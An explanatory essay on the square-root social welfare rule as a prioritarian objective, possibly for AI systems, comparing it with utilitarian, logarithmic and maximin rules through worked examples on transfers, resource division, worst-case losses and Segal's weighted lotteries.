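# Adding up the square roots of people's benefits: an egalitarian objective for AI and what it allows to happen to the worst-off

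## What does it mean to add up the square roots of people's benefits?

The square-root rule ranks outcomes by how well the people in them fare. Each person gets a number for how well off they are, the square roots of those numbers are added up, and the outcome with the larger total ranks higher. Square roots grow more slowly as numbers get larger, so the same gain adds more to the total when it goes to someone who has little. The rule has been defended in welfare economics as a compromise between efficiency and justice, and philosophers use it as a simple example of giving priority to the worse off. Rules of the same general form also appear in proposals for what AI systems should aim at.

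Suppose two people's benefits are 1 and 100 in one outcome, and 36 each in another. Adding the benefits gives 101 for the first outcome and 72 for the second, so the first ranks higher. Adding their square roots gives 1 + 10 = 11 for the first and 6 + 6 = 12 for the second, so the second ranks higher. The second outcome has 29 fewer units of total benefit, but the square-root rule still favours it because the worse-off person has 36 instead of 1.

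A benefit here is a number for how well a person fares, on a scale that allows comparison between people. In the example, the numbers are levels of well-being. In some applications they are instead gains from a baseline, such as what a patient gets out of a drug, and this can change what the rule recommends. Economists usually write "utility", but the philosopher Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, would like to see that word dropped because economists use it to mean both a person's good and a number that merely represents what the person prefers. He thinks they have switched from one meaning to the other without noticing.

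A formula that turns everyone's benefits into one number is a social welfare function. As *Aligned with Whom?* (2022), a paper on goals for AI systems, explains the idea, the function gives each available choice a score for how desirable it is for society, and the choice with the highest score is by definition the one society would adopt. The simplest such function is the utilitarian sum, which adds benefits untransformed. Maximin, which economists associate with the philosopher John Rawls, ranks outcomes by the benefit of the worst-off person alone. The square-root rule lies between them, and a third invented outcome, (25, 64), makes all three disagree about which is best:

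| Rule | Formula | (1, 100) | (36, 36) | (25, 64) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | W = Σb | **101** | 72 | 89 |
| Square-root rule | W = Σ√b | 11 | 12 | **13** |
| Maximin | W = lowest b | 1 | **36** | 25 |

Here b is one person's benefit, Σ means "add up over everyone", and W is the score. The square root is a concave transform, meaning an increasing curve that flattens, so each further unit of benefit adds less than the one before. The curve never stops rising, so making anyone better off raises the total, however well off they already are.

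The rule works only if one unit means the same amount of benefit for everybody and zero is a meaningful point, because a square root depends on how far a number is from zero. Doubling every number leaves the ranking unchanged, since every total grows by the same factor. But adding ten to every number can change the ranking: (1, 100) starts below (36, 36) and ends above it. In *Equality or Priority?*, the lecture that set the terms of this debate, the philosopher Parfit (1995) uses similar figures but warns that their precision is misleading, since differences in how well off people are may be imprecise in reality and not only in our knowledge of them. His argument needs only the idea that some people are worse off than others by more or less, whereas taking square roots requires actual numbers.

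Σ√b also counts only benefits. It leaves out who earned what, who owns what and who promised what to whom, except where these affect how well people fare. Some philosophers reject the whole exercise for this reason. Parfit mentions Robert Nozick, who held that most goods already belong to particular people and so are not up for distribution. Parfit sets this objection aside by considering only cases in which nobody has a special claim. *Aligned with Whom?* similarly warns that social welfare functions, as people commonly use them, may miss duties and other considerations that a society regards as important. The formula also doesn't specify whether to measure benefits over a year or a lifetime, and someone can be badly off this year but very well off over a lifetime. Parfit assumes, for simplicity, that the two coincide.

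### Two kinds of flattening

The rule is different from the familiar point that an extra thousand dollars does more for a poor person than for a rich one, which economists call diminishing marginal utility. Utilitarians already accept that point. *The Equality Objection* (MacAskill, Meissner and Chappell, 2023), a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism, argues that it gives them a strong reason to move resources from richer people to poorer people. Such redistribution raises the plain sum of well-being, so utilitarians can support it without taking square roots of well-being.

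Well-being rises more slowly than income, and the square-root rule makes a person's contribution to the total rise more slowly still. Suppose, for illustration, that a person's well-being is the square root of their income in dollars. Someone on $10,000 then has a well-being of 100, and someone on $160,000 has 400. A utilitarian adds these two numbers. The square-root rule first takes their square roots, then adds the results, 10 and 20. The richer person has sixteen times the income and four times the well-being, but contributes only twice as much to the total.

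In Parfit's examples, each extra unit is a roughly equal benefit whoever receives it, so a person who rises from 99 to 100 gains as much as one who rises from 9 to 10. Without that stipulation, he says, we could not ask whether a benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off. Under the square-root rule, it does, because the rise from 9 to 10 adds about 0.16 to the total and the rise from 99 to 100 adds about 0.05. Parfit calls the general idea the "diminishing marginal moral importance" of utility.

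In ordinary cases both kinds of flattening favour the poor, but they can favour different people when the worse-off person is hard to help. Parfit borrows a case from Thomas Nagel, who imagines having one healthy child and one with a painful handicap. The family can move to a city, where the second child could get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the first would flourish. The suburb would do more for the first child than the city would for the second, so a utilitarian picks the suburb. Nagel thinks it more urgent to benefit the handicapped child, though he allows that other considerations may outweigh the urgency. Parfit gives figures for a choice of this type, in which either A is at 20 and B at 10, or A is at 25 and B at 9. Parfit does not apply the square-root rule to these figures, but it gives totals of about 7.6 for the first outcome and exactly 8 for the second. Priority for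 the worse-off is a matter of degree, and the rule favours the second outcome because the extra weight it gives B's loss is too small to outweigh A's larger gain.

Utilitarians have a reply that goes to the root of the matter. People who say that well-being should count for less as it rises may simply be thinking of money. MacAskill, Meissner and Chappell offer a choice between 1,000 people all at well-being 45, and 500 people at 80 with another 500 at 20. The second has the larger sum, 50,000 against 45,000, and many people nevertheless favour the first. The three suspect that readers treat the numbers as quantities of stuff, a mistake the psychologist Joshua Greene has described, when by definition a unit of well-being is worth the same to its recipient at any level. (On the square-root rule, as it happens, the two outcomes tie exactly, because √80 + √20 is twice √45.)

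This is a plausible explanation of untutored intuitions, but a weaker objection to the rule itself. The rule sets how much a unit of benefit should count when one person's interests compete with another's, not how much the unit is worth to the person who gets it. Somebody can accept that weighting with Parfit's stipulation firmly in mind.

It is harder to say what a unit of well-being is. MacAskill, Meissner and Chappell describe a standard definition based on gambles, in which an outcome gives a person 100 units if that person ought to be indifferent between it and a coin toss for 200 units or nothing. Other definitions are possible, but Broome insists that anyone who wants well-being to count for less as it rises must explain how to measure it in a way that does not already build in how much it counts. If there is no such measure, there is no quantity for the second flattening to apply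 to.

### Priority and equality

A rule like this is not egalitarian in Parfit's strict sense of the word. Egalitarians in that sense believe that it is in itself bad if some people are worse off than others. He argues that this commits them to seeing something good in closing a gap by making the better-off worse off, even when nobody gains. This is the levelling-down objection. Some egalitarians accept the consequence. Parfit quotes Larry Temkin, who says that a world where only some people are blind is in one respect worse than a world where everyone is, but adds that this is no reason to blind anybody, since equality is not all that matters.

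Parfit's alternative is the Priority View: "Benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are." Philosophers now call it prioritarianism. The worse off get priority because of how badly off they are in absolute terms, whether or not anyone else is better off. Parfit compares them to people high on a mountain, who would find it just as hard to breathe if nobody were further down. He leaves open how much priority the worse off should get and says that we must use our judgement. The square-root rule is one way to set that amount.

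The formula doesn't compare people, because each person contributes one term, √b, that depends only on their own benefit. If a third person with the same benefit in both distributions is added to the opening example, both sums grow by the same amount, so (36, 36) stays ahead of (1, 100) by one however well or badly off that person is. Broome calls this property, that unaffected people make no difference to the ranking, strong separability. He defines prioritarian rules as those that value equality and have this property. For contrast, he constructs a rule that multiplies the well-being of each pair of people and adds up the products. Under that rule, if the third person is at 10, (36, 36) is ahead by 2,016 to 1,110. If the third person is at 100, (1, 100) is ahead by 10,200 to 8,496, although nothing has changed for the first two people (these numbers are calculated from Broome's formula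 and are not his own).

People call the square-root rule egalitarian because it satisfies the Pigou–Dalton principle, the usual test in economics of whether a rule values equality. Under this principle, moving well-being from a better-off person to a worse-off one makes things better, so long as the total stays the same and the two do not swap places. For example, moving 24 units from the better-off person to the worse-off one turns (1, 49) into (25, 25). The sum stays at 50, so a utilitarian sees no improvement, but the square-root total rises from 8 to 10. Any curve that flattens throughout gives this result, because the units add more to the worse-off person's score than they take from the better-off person's. Oddly, maximin fails the test, as Broome notes, because a transfer between two people who are both above the worst-off person leaves its score unchanged.

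Parfit grants the point about transfers. The Priority View has what Nagel calls a built-in bias towards equality, and Parfit is willing to call its holders egalitarian in a "second, looser sense", but he maintains that they value equality only as a means. Broome sees no basis for that claim. He says the square-root formula favours equal distributions by mathematical necessity, and he cannot see in what sense his pairwise rule values equality for its own sake while the square-root rule does not.

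Broome thinks the levelling-down objection also fails. The value of any outcome can be written as total well-being minus a penalty for inequality, and for the square-root rule he takes the penalty to be the sum of benefits minus the sum of their square roots. Pulling the better-off down shrinks that penalty, so levelling down is an improvement in one respect for prioritarians too. His penalty is crude, since it comes to 60 for (36, 36), where there is no inequality, but a better measure gives the same result. The outcome (1, 100) scores the same as one with both people at 30.25, so its inequality wastes 101 − 60.5 = 40.5 units, and reducing the second person's benefit to 1 cuts the waste to zero. The overall score falls from 11 to 2, however, and because levelling down always lowers the score, the rule never recommends it. Broome seems right that levelling down cannot separate prioritarians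 from egalitarians, though separability can.

### Where the rule comes from

Economists used flattening curves to measure inequality well before Parfit's 1991 lecture. Atkinson (1970), in *On the measurement of inequality*, built a measure of income inequality from a family of these curves, with a single parameter that reflects the "relative inequality aversion" of whoever is judging (*Comparing Income Distributions*, 2021). Aaberge et al. (2017) credit the article with radically changing how economists think about inequality, but note that Serge-Christophe Kolm had independently advanced similar ideas. The square root is one of Atkinson's curves, though he applied them to incomes, not well-being. Segal (2006), in *Fair Bias*, specifically defended the sum of square roots as a way to share out chances at a good that cannot be split. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, proposed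 that an AI system should maximize the average of people's ratings of possible futures after applying a concave curve to each rating, but did not specify the curve. In 2024 the philosopher Frank Hong took the square root of the well-being of whole groups to ask how much of the universe's resources should stay with humanity if digital minds could make far better use of them.

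## How much priority does the square root give to those with less, and how unequal can the result be?

A small gain to someone whose benefit is b adds 1/(2√b) to the sum of square roots for every unit gained. This is the slope of the square-root curve at b, and it acts as a weight on that person's gains. The weight is 1/2 at a benefit of 1 and 1/20 at a benefit of 100, so a small gain to someone at 1 counts ten times as much as the same gain to someone at 100. The relative weight of two people's gains depends only on the ratio of their benefits. Someone with four times as much as another person has half the weight, and someone with a hundred times as much has a tenth, whether the levels are 1 and 100 or 50 and 5,000.

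The factor of ten holds only for small gains, because the weight on a person's gains falls as their benefit rises. A one-unit gain from 1 to 2 adds 0.41 to the total, and one from 100 to 101 adds 0.05, so the first counts a little over eight times as much as the second.

### How much loss is a transfer worth?

In 1975 the economist Arthur Okun proposed a thought experiment in which people's choices show how much priority they give to those with less. The Incidental Economist's *Okun's leaky-bucket experiment* quotes the passage. Affluent families have about $45,000 a year after tax and poor families about $5,000, and there are four times as many poor families. A tax of $4,000 on each affluent family would pay for a grant of $1,000 to each poor one, but the money has to travel in a leaky bucket. The leak stands for administrative costs and weaker incentives to work. Okun asks how much could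 leak out before the transfer stopped being worth making. He would accept 60%, though he says no answer can be right or wrong.

The square-root rule sets a definite limit on how much of a transfer can be lost along the way. In a small transfer from a person at 100 to a person at 1, each unit taken lowers the total by about 1/20, and each unit that arrives raises it by about 1/2. The transfer therefore raises the total if more than a tenth of it arrives, so just under 90% can be lost. Larger transfers narrow the gap between the two people, so a smaller share can be lost. Taking 19 units from the person at 100 leaves 81 and lowers that person's square root from 10 to 9. To offset this, the person at 1 must reach 4, so at least 3 of the 19 units must arrive and up to about 84% can be lost. If the transfer takes 51 units, the limit is about 71%.

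*Lessons from the Old Masters on Assessing Equity and Efficiency* (Gaspar, Mauro and Poghosyan, 2017) gives the largest acceptable leak for small transfers as 1 − (poor/rich)^ε, where ε is inequality aversion and the square root corresponds to ε = 1/2. By the paper's calculations, an observer with that ε would accept a leak of up to 29% if the rich household had twice the poor one's income, 50% if it had four times as much, and 80% if it had 25 times as much. Okun's own answer implies an ε of about 0.43, which is slightly less inequality aversion than the square root implies. The square root would put the limit in his example at about 65%.

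These figures are about income, but the square-root rule applies to well-being, which rises more slowly as income grows. Suppose again that a person's well-being is the square root of their income. A utilitarian would then accept a leak of up to 67% in a small transfer across Okun's nine-to-one gap, which is more than Okun was willing to accept. Taking the square root of well-being as well would raise the limit to 81%. On that assumption, somebody who shares Okun's view about money has no reason to give the worse-off more priority than utilitarians do.

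Surveys give no clear guide either. Gaspar and colleagues describe a study in which Pirttilä and Uusitalo asked 3,000 Finnish adults about a transfer from the top tenth of earners to the bottom tenth, with different leaks for different groups of respondents. Even with the smallest leak, 50%, which corresponds to ε = 1/2, fewer than 30% were in favour. That suggests the median respondent was less averse to inequality than the square root implies. But when the same people chose between whole distributions of income, most picked the least unequal one, and the median ε was three or more. Gaspar and colleagues say that nobody fully understands why different methods give such different results.

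### Where the square root sits among similar rules

The square root belongs to Atkinson's family of curves, in which a person with benefit b contributes b^(1−ε)/(1−ε), or log b when ε = 1. Setting ε to 1/2 gives 2√b, and the factor of two doesn't change the ranking of outcomes. Engineers and operations researchers call the family alpha-fairness and write α for ε. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012), in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, trace it to Atkinson, who adapted ideas about individuals' aversion to risk to describe aversion to inequality.

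For every ε other than 1, a given percentage rise in a person's benefit changes their contribution by the same percentage at every level. Under the square-root rule, doubling someone's benefit always multiplies their contribution by about 1.41. Under the logarithm, it always adds the same fixed amount. Rules with different values of ε differ in how they trade one person's benefit against another's. Chen and Hooker (2021), in *A Guide to Formulating Equity and Fairness in an Optimization Model*, express this trade-off as the loss to a better-off person that cancels out a one-unit gain to a worse-off one, which is (rich/poor)^ε. They add that ε has no apparent meaning outside the formula, so it is not obvious which value suits a given problem.

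Atkinson made the parameter easier to grasp by using the equally distributed equivalent, the level of benefit that would score the same as the actual distribution if everyone had it. For (1, 100) under the square-root rule, this is 30.25, the figure from the discussion of levelling down, while the mean is 50.5. As *Comparing Income Distributions* explains, Atkinson measured inequality by the percentage by which the equivalent falls below the mean. Here it is 40%, so someone who accepts the rule would give up as much as 40% of the total benefit to have the rest shared equally.

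For the square root, this penalty (the mean minus the equally distributed equivalent) equals the variance of the square roots, which is their average squared distance from their mean. In the example, the square roots are 1 and 10, and each is 4.5 from their mean of 5.5. The variance is therefore 4.5² = 20.25, which equals 50.5 − 30.25. So with a fixed number of people, the square-root rule ranks outcomes by average benefit minus the variance of the square roots.

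The table compares the rules on the same two people, one at 1 and the other at 100. All its figures follow from the formulas above.

| Rule | ε | Weight on a small gain at 1, relative to 100 | Leak at which a small transfer stops being worthwhile | Equally distributed equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | 0 | 1 | 0% | 50.5 |
| Square-root rule | 1/2 | 10 | 90% | 30.25 |
| Logarithmic rule | 1 | 100 | 99% | 10 |
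| Maximin | infinity | unlimited | 100% | 1 |

### Dividing resources between people who use them differently

So far we have taken people's benefits as given. Often the choice is how to divide money, medicine or time, and people differ in how much they benefit from it. Suppose two people share 12 units of some resource. The first person gets 2 units of benefit from each unit and the second gets 1, so their conversion rates are 2 and 1. Benefits here are levels of well-being, and neither person has any without the resource.

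Under the square-root rule, the first person gets 8 units of the resource and the second gets 4, which gives them benefits of 16 and 4. This division is best because a little more of the resource would add the same amount to the sum of square roots whichever person received it. The first person gains 2 units of benefit per unit of resource, with a weight of 1/8, and the second gains 1 unit, with a weight of 1/4. Both products are 1/4, so no shift in either direction would raise the sum.

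The same reasoning works for any number of people. If person i has conversion rate a, the rule equalizes a/√b across everyone, so benefits end up in proportion to a² and resources in proportion to a. For the rest of the family, benefits are in proportion to a^(1/ε) and resources to a^(1/ε − 1). (Hong's question about sharing the universe's resources between humanity and digital minds is a division of this kind.)

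| Rule | Resources (rates 2 and 1) | Benefits | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | 12 and 0 | 24 and 0 | 24 |
| Square-root rule | 8 and 4 | 16 and 4 | 20 |
| Logarithmic rule | 6 and 6 | 12 and 6 | 18 |
| Maximin | 4 and 8 | 8 and 8 | 16 |

The square-root rule leaves the person who is worse at using the resource much better off than the utilitarian sum does, but someone twice as good at using it still ends up four times as well off. A tenfold difference in ability would become a hundredfold difference in benefit. At ε = 1 everyone gets the same amount of the resource, and the person who is worse at using it gets more than the other only when ε is above 1.

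Chen and Hooker (2022), in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, tried the square-root rule on a problem with this structure. A bank has a limited fund to lend, and an applicant's expected benefit is the size of the loan multiplied by the probability of repaying it. That probability is the conversion rate, so someone half as likely to repay as another applicant gets half the loan and a quarter of the expected benefit, unless either loan reaches the amount requested. The data came from 1,000 people in a German credit dataset, in which younger people were less likely to count as good risks. In one experiment, they built each of four rules into the training of the model that classified applicants. When social welfare had a small role in training, the logarithmic rule and maximin narrowed the gap between younger and older applicants, while the square root and the utilitarian sum reduced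 it only slightly. With a larger role, all four rules narrowed it effectively. The study is small and its loan requests were randomly generated, but its results are consistent with the square root being a fairly mild departure from utilitarianism.

The square-root rule fails the Weak Equity Axiom, which the economist Amartya Sen proposed in *On Economic Inequality* (1973). The axiom concerns two people, one of whom is worse off than the other at every level of income, for instance because of a disability. It requires that the best division of a fixed total give that person more income than the other. In the example above, the second person benefits less from any given amount of the resource, so the axiom would give them more than half of the 12 units, but the square-root rule gives them only 4. Every rule with ε below 1 gives such a person the smaller share. The logarithmic rule also fails,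 because it gives both people equal shares.

A prioritarian can reply that the second person does get priority. At the chosen division, a unit of benefit to them counts twice as much as a unit to the first person, but it also takes twice as much of the resource to produce. Prioritarianism is a claim about how much benefits matter, and it doesn't imply that the worse-off should get more resources whatever those resources achieve. To satisfy the axiom here, a rule would have to count each further unit of benefit more than twice as much for someone who has half the benefit of another person. This is a stronger priority than many people who favour the worse-off may have in mind.

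The reply is stronger when the second person can hardly benefit, for example if their conversion rate is 0.01 instead of 1. The axiom would then require giving them more than 6 of the 12 units, which would raise their benefit by about 0.06 and lower the first person's by at least 12. But the square-root rule leaves the second person with one forty-thousandth of the first person's benefit. An objector can accept that efficiency matters and still doubt that such a division gives priority to the worse-off.

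Chen and Hooker raise a similar worry about the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution, which gives everyone the same fraction of the most they could have. They say it might devote treatment to people with colds so that they reach the same fraction of their potential health as patients with kidney failure, and they ask why potential that some people have by luck should matter to a fair division at all. In the example with rates 2 and 1, that rule would give both people half of their potential. The square-root rule gives the first person two thirds and the second one third, so it favours greater potential even more. Chen and Hooker see it as an advantage of the alpha family that its parameter can be raised to prevent such results, but the square root's value of 1/2 is too low for that.

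How much priority a disadvantaged person gets depends heavily on whether they have a lower conversion rate or a lower starting point. Suppose the first person starts at 16 and the second at 0, with conversion rates still 2 and 1. With only 4 units to share, the square-root rule gives them all to the second person, which satisfies Sen's axiom. As the stock grows, the first person's share rises, and beyond 16 units the first person gets more than the second. A disabled person who starts out much worse off can therefore get all of the resources when they are scarce but less than half when they are plentiful.

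*Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization* (Chen, Hooker and Leben, 2024) combines the two kinds of disadvantage in a model of selection for something like a loan or a job interview. Each candidate has a starting level and a gain from selection, and the rule picks the candidates whose selection raises social welfare most. Under the square root, a gain of 3 to someone at 1 ties with a gain of 9 to someone at 16, because each raises the person's square root by 1. In one scenario, a disadvantaged group starts lower and also tends to gain less from selection, as when its members are less likely to get the job after an interview. Raising ε means more people from that group are selected, but still fewer than in a second scenario, where some of the group's members gain more than anyone else. Chen and colleagues attribute this difference to the greater cost of fairness in the first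 scenario.

### What happens near zero

The weight 1/(2√b) grows without limit as b approaches zero. If a resource can be divided into arbitrarily small amounts, a small enough amount adds more to the total when it goes to someone with no benefit than to someone who already has some, however poorly the first person converts it. Everyone who can benefit from the resource therefore ends up with some benefit, though it may be very little, as with the conversion rate of 0.01.

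When goods come in lumps, however, the square-root rule can leave someone with nothing. The weight is infinite at zero but falls at once, and the whole rise from 0 to 1 adds exactly 1 to the total. A rise from 100 to 101 adds about 0.0499, so 20 of them fall just short of 1 and 21 exceed it. If a hospital can afford either a treatment that takes one person from 0 to 1 or one that takes 21 people from 100 to 101, under the square-root rule it should choose the second, and the first person gets nothing. Under the logarithmic rule, no number of people going from 100 to 101 would outweigh the first person's gain, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

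The square root's finite value at zero also limits how unequal an outcome can be and still tie with an equal one. Chen and Hooker show that when ε is 1 or more, an equal outcome can be exactly as good as one in which one person has arbitrarily more than the other. The logarithmic rule, for example, scores (10, 10), (1, 100), (0.1, 1,000) and so on without limit equally. Chen and Hooker call this an anomaly and note that it disappears when ε is below 1. Under the square-root rule, the most unequal outcome that ties with (10, 10) is (0, 40).

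This is hardly a point in the rule's favour from an egalitarian perspective. The list of ties ends at (0, 40) because the poorer person has nothing left to lose, and (0, 41) ranks above (10, 10). In larger groups, the richest person needs more to produce such a tie. Ten people at 100 each tie with one person at 10,000 and nine at zero, which is ten times the total benefit. In general, an outcome that leaves all but one of n people with nothing ties with equality when that one person has n² times the equal level.

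### The worst cases

Both kinds of loss have known limits. The first, the price of fairness, is the percentage by which the sum of benefits under a fairer rule falls short of the largest possible sum. *The Price of Fairness*, by Farias, Trichakis and Bertsimas, introduced this measure and studied it for the logarithmic rule and maximin. Bertsimas and colleagues later extended it to every ε above zero and defined a price of efficiency, which is the percentage by which the worst-off person's benefit falls short of what maximin would have secured. A convinced prioritarian would not regard a smaller sum as a loss in itself, but the price of fairness still shows how far the rule departs from utilitarianism.

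Their results assume that benefits can vary continuously and that each person could reach the same maximum if everyone else were ignored. With ε = 1/2 and n people, the fraction of the largest possible sum that survives is at least the minimum of (x³ + n − x) / (x³ + (n − x)x), where x ranges from 1 to n. For four people, the formulas of Bertsimas and colleagues give these limits:

| Rule | Largest loss of total benefit | Largest shortfall of the worst-off person, compared with maximin |
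|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | 0% | 100% |
| Square-root rule | 18% | 83% |
| Logarithmic rule | 25% | 56% |
| Maximin | 36% | 0% |

The square-root rule can lose up to about a fifth of the total benefit, and it guarantees the worst-off person only about a sixth of what they could have had. Both limits get worse in larger groups. For 100 people, the rule can lose 64% of the total, and the worst-off person's benefit can be 99.98% lower than under maximin. As the number of people, n, grows, the guaranteed fraction of the total shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−1/3), and the worst-off person's guarantee shrinks much faster, roughly in proportion to 1/n².

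The worst cases can arise in ordinary settings. Bertsimas and colleagues build theirs from people who need different amounts of a shared resource, for example in a data network. Suppose that a network has two links, that two short connections each use a different link and two long connections each use both, and that a connection's benefit is its speed. Maximizing the utilitarian sum gives each short connection a full link, for a total of 2. The square-root rule gives the short ones 2/3 each and the long ones 1/6 each, for a total of 1.67, which is a loss of 17% and close to the limit for four recipients.

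More troubling, the square-root rule can leave the worst-off person with far less than maximin would give them. In one example, three people each need about 30% of a resource to reach their maximum benefit, and a fourth needs all of it. Maximin would bring everyone to 52% of their maximum. The square-root rule brings the first three to their maximum and gives the fourth the remainder, which is enough for about 9%. Maximizing the utilitarian sum would produce the same division, so the extra weight the square root puts on the fourth person's gains makes no difference to what they get in this case.

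Based on the limits for four parties, Bertsimas and colleagues advise a manager to choose an ε between roughly 1/2 and 2, or else to go to one of the extremes. Below 1/2, they argue, the manager might as well be utilitarian, since that would gain a lot of efficiency for a small loss of fairness. The square root (ε = 1/2) is at the bottom of their range, and a manager who wanted to balance the two worst-case losses would choose an ε of about 2.

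The limits also get worse when people's maximum benefits differ. In the example with 12 units and conversion rates of 2 and 1, one person could reach 24 and the other 12. The total under the square-root rule was 17% below the highest possible, compared with a limit of about 7% for two people with equal maximums.

Actual losses can be much smaller. Bertsimas and colleagues used historical data on about 4,000 flights a day, run by four airlines, to reallocate landing and take-off slots in bad weather. They measured each airline's benefit as its reduction in delay compared with the existing system. Minimizing total delay cut it by roughly 10%, but some airlines gained nothing while others gained a great deal. With ε of 1/2, 1 and 2, a relatively small part of this reduction was lost, and more was lost as ε rose. Under maximin, all four airlines gained almost the same amount.

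## Why use a square root rather than another curve?

The advice that a manager choose an ε between roughly 1/2 and 2 allows a wide range, and it is based on worst-case losses rather than on an idea of what people are owed. Segal argues more directly for 1/2 by showing that a way of running lotteries that many people find fair leads to the sum of square roots.

### From a lottery to a formula

Some goods, such as a donated organ, can't be divided. If two people have equal claims to one, tossing a coin seems fair, but it is less clear what to do when one claim is stronger. Broome (1984), in *Selecting people randomly*, asked when fairness requires choosing at random and argued that a utilitarian approach to the question is inadequate. On his theory, fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. As Sharadin (2016) explains in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims*,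 Broome proposes a weighted lottery as a substitute when the good can't be divided, so that someone whose claim is twice as strong gets twice the chance.

Segal measures the strength of a person's claim to a good by how much they would benefit from it. Benefits are gains from a baseline, with going without the good counted as zero. Suppose one person would gain 30 and another 15. Chances proportional to their claims would be 2/3 and 1/3, so their expected benefits would be 30 × 2/3 = 20 and 15 × 1/3 = 5. A utilitarian would give the good to the first person outright, because any chance for the second lowers the expected total.

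Now apply the square-root rule to these expected benefits. If p is the first person's chance, the rule picks the p that makes √(30p) + √(15(1 − p)) as large as possible. Setting the derivative to zero gives

½√(30/p) = ½√(15/(1 − p)), so 30/p = 15/(1 − p) and p = 2/3.

The total is then about 6.71, compared with 6.61 for a coin toss and 5.48 for giving the good to the first person outright. The same algebra works for any claims and any number of claimants. The last section showed that the square-root rule divides a resource in proportion to conversion rates, and this is the same result with the chance of getting the good as the resource.

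Segal also proves the converse, that no other social welfare function gives proportional chances for every set of claims, except those that rank outcomes in the same way. With claims of 30 and 15, raising the first person's expected benefit by 2 units lowers the second person's by 1. If (20, 5) is the best available point, those two changes must matter equally there, so a unit for the second person must count twice as much as a unit for the first. Other claims fix the weights at other points, and together they cover every pair of positive benefits. The weights are always inversely proportional to the square roots of the benefits, as in this example, where √20 is twice √5.

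The proof needs exact proportion, but Segal quotes Broome as saying that he does "not mean 'proportion' to be taken too precisely". Broome requires only that equal claims get equal satisfaction, stronger claims get more, and weaker claims get some. Every ε strictly between 0 and 1 meets these requirements. With ε = 1/3, chances are in proportion to the squares of the claims, so the person who would gain 30 gets a chance of 4/5 and the other still gets 1/5. Segal calls exact proportion natural, but he gives no separate argument for preferring it to a lottery like this.

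### Boats, islands and medicine

Another way to make chances proportional leads to the logarithmic rule, which ranks outcomes by the product of benefits. The philosopher Frances Kamm makes one such suggestion for a choice between saving five people and saving one, which is to give the groups chances of 5/6 and 1/6, in proportion to their size. Segal uses a smaller case, in which a boat can carry 200 lb and make one trip. Two people weigh 100 lb each, a third weighs 200 lb, and survival is worth 1 to each.

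Kamm's procedure gives the lighter pair a 2/3 chance of rescue and the heavier person 1/3. If p is the pair's chance, these figures maximize the product of the three expected benefits, p × p × (1 − p). The square-root rule instead maximizes 2√p + √(1 − p), which gives the pair a 4/5 chance and the heavier person 1/5.

Segal admits that a ratio of four to one is puzzling, because a lighter person needs half as much of the boat as the heavier person, not a quarter. He suggests imagining a draw in which each of the two lighter people holds 40% of the tickets and the heavier person holds 20%. If either lighter person wins, there is room for the other, so each has a 0.8 chance of surviving, compared with 0.2 for the heavier person. He compares this to a single dose of medicine that would save one patient with a probability of 1/2 and another with a probability of 1/4. If their chances of getting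 the dose are proportional to these probabilities, they are 2/3 and 1/3. The patients' chances of survival are then 1/3 and 1/12, which is again four to one, because the first patient is twice as likely to get the dose and twice as likely to be saved by it.

This explains where the ratio comes from, but not whether it is fair. Kamm's figures also come from a draw, in which each of the three people holds a third of the tickets. So the two rules differ on whether a lighter person should have twice as many tickets as a heavier one, on top of the advantage of sharing a boat with another ticket-holder. In Kamm's original case, the square-root rule would give the single person one chance in 26 instead of one in six. Each of the five would hold five times as many tickets as that person, although all six have the same amount to lose.

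The volcanic island is a better test. Before an eruption, 100 people are waiting at the north end of an island and 50 at the south end, and a boat can make one trip to one end. If the boat has 50 seats or fewer, both rules send it north with a chance of 2/3, which gives everyone on the island the same chance of rescue. Segal is unsure of the exact chances for bigger boats, but he is confident that the chance of going north should rise with the number of seats, because any seats beyond the fiftieth would be empty on a trip south. The square-root rule raises it to 3/4 with 75 seats and 4/5 with 100, while the product rule keeps it at 2/3.

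In a more extreme version, one island has 1,000 people on it, another 1,000 islands have one person each, and the boat has 1,000 seats. Maximizing the product sends the boat to the crowded island half the time, and the other half it comes back with a single passenger. The square-root rule sends it to the crowded island 1,000 times out of 1,001, which Segal finds much more reasonable.

Most people would probably agree with Segal about both islands. The two cases count against the logarithm, but they don't single out the square root, because any ε between 0 and 1 makes the chance of going north rise with the number of seats. Segal compares only ε = 1/2 and ε = 1, and the other rows in this table extend his calculations to other curves in the family.

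| ε | Chance for a claim of 30 against one of 15 | Chance for two people against one in the boat | Chance for the crowded island |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 89% | 94% | almost 100% |
| 1/2 (square root) | 67% | 80% | 99.9% |
| 3/4 | 56% | 72% | 91% |
| 1 (logarithm) | 50% | 67% | 50% |
| 2 | 41% | 59% | 3% |

Segal also tries the rules on a medicine that can be shared. A hospital has 180 units for two patients. The first needs one unit a day to stay alive, and the second needs two. Each patient's benefit is the number of days they live. If the hospital has to hand out all the units at once, the square-root rule gives the first patient 120 units and the second 60, so they live for 120 and 30 days. The product rule gives them 90 units each, so they live for 90 and 45 days. Maximin gives them 60 days each.

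Segal himself doesn't always favour the square root here. If the medicine arrives in daily deliveries, he thinks it most natural to keep both patients alive for 60 days, since the same decision recurs every morning and should get the same answer. For the single handout, he defends the square-root rule with a case in which the second patient needs nine units a day. The rule then lets the first patient live for 162 days and the second for two, while equal survival would give them 18 days each. Segal finds the first division "a lot more reasonable". Someone who cares about the worst-off may well disagree, and the comparison leaves out maximising the product of their survival times, which would give them 90 days and 10. Segal grants that an equal division sometimes seems right even when people's claims differ, and he doesn't claim that his rule covers every situation.

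### Is a fair lottery also the best choice?

Kamm thinks some differences in benefit should not affect a lottery. In her flower case, a runaway trolley will kill one person on the left track or one person on the right, and sending it right would also destroy flowers that many people enjoy. She thinks the flowers should play no part in the decision. Segal agrees that they shouldn't settle who lives, but he would let them slightly raise the odds of sending the trolley left. If destroying the flowers would deprive ten other people of a thousandth of their benefit each, the square-root rule sends the trolley left with a probability of 0.504.

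His reason is that the alternative involves a sudden jump, because if small differences don't matter and large ones are decisive, at some point a tiny extra difference must turn a coin toss into a certainty. This is a good argument for weighted lotteries, but as Segal says, other concave rules also give a figure slightly above one half, such as about 0.501 for the product.

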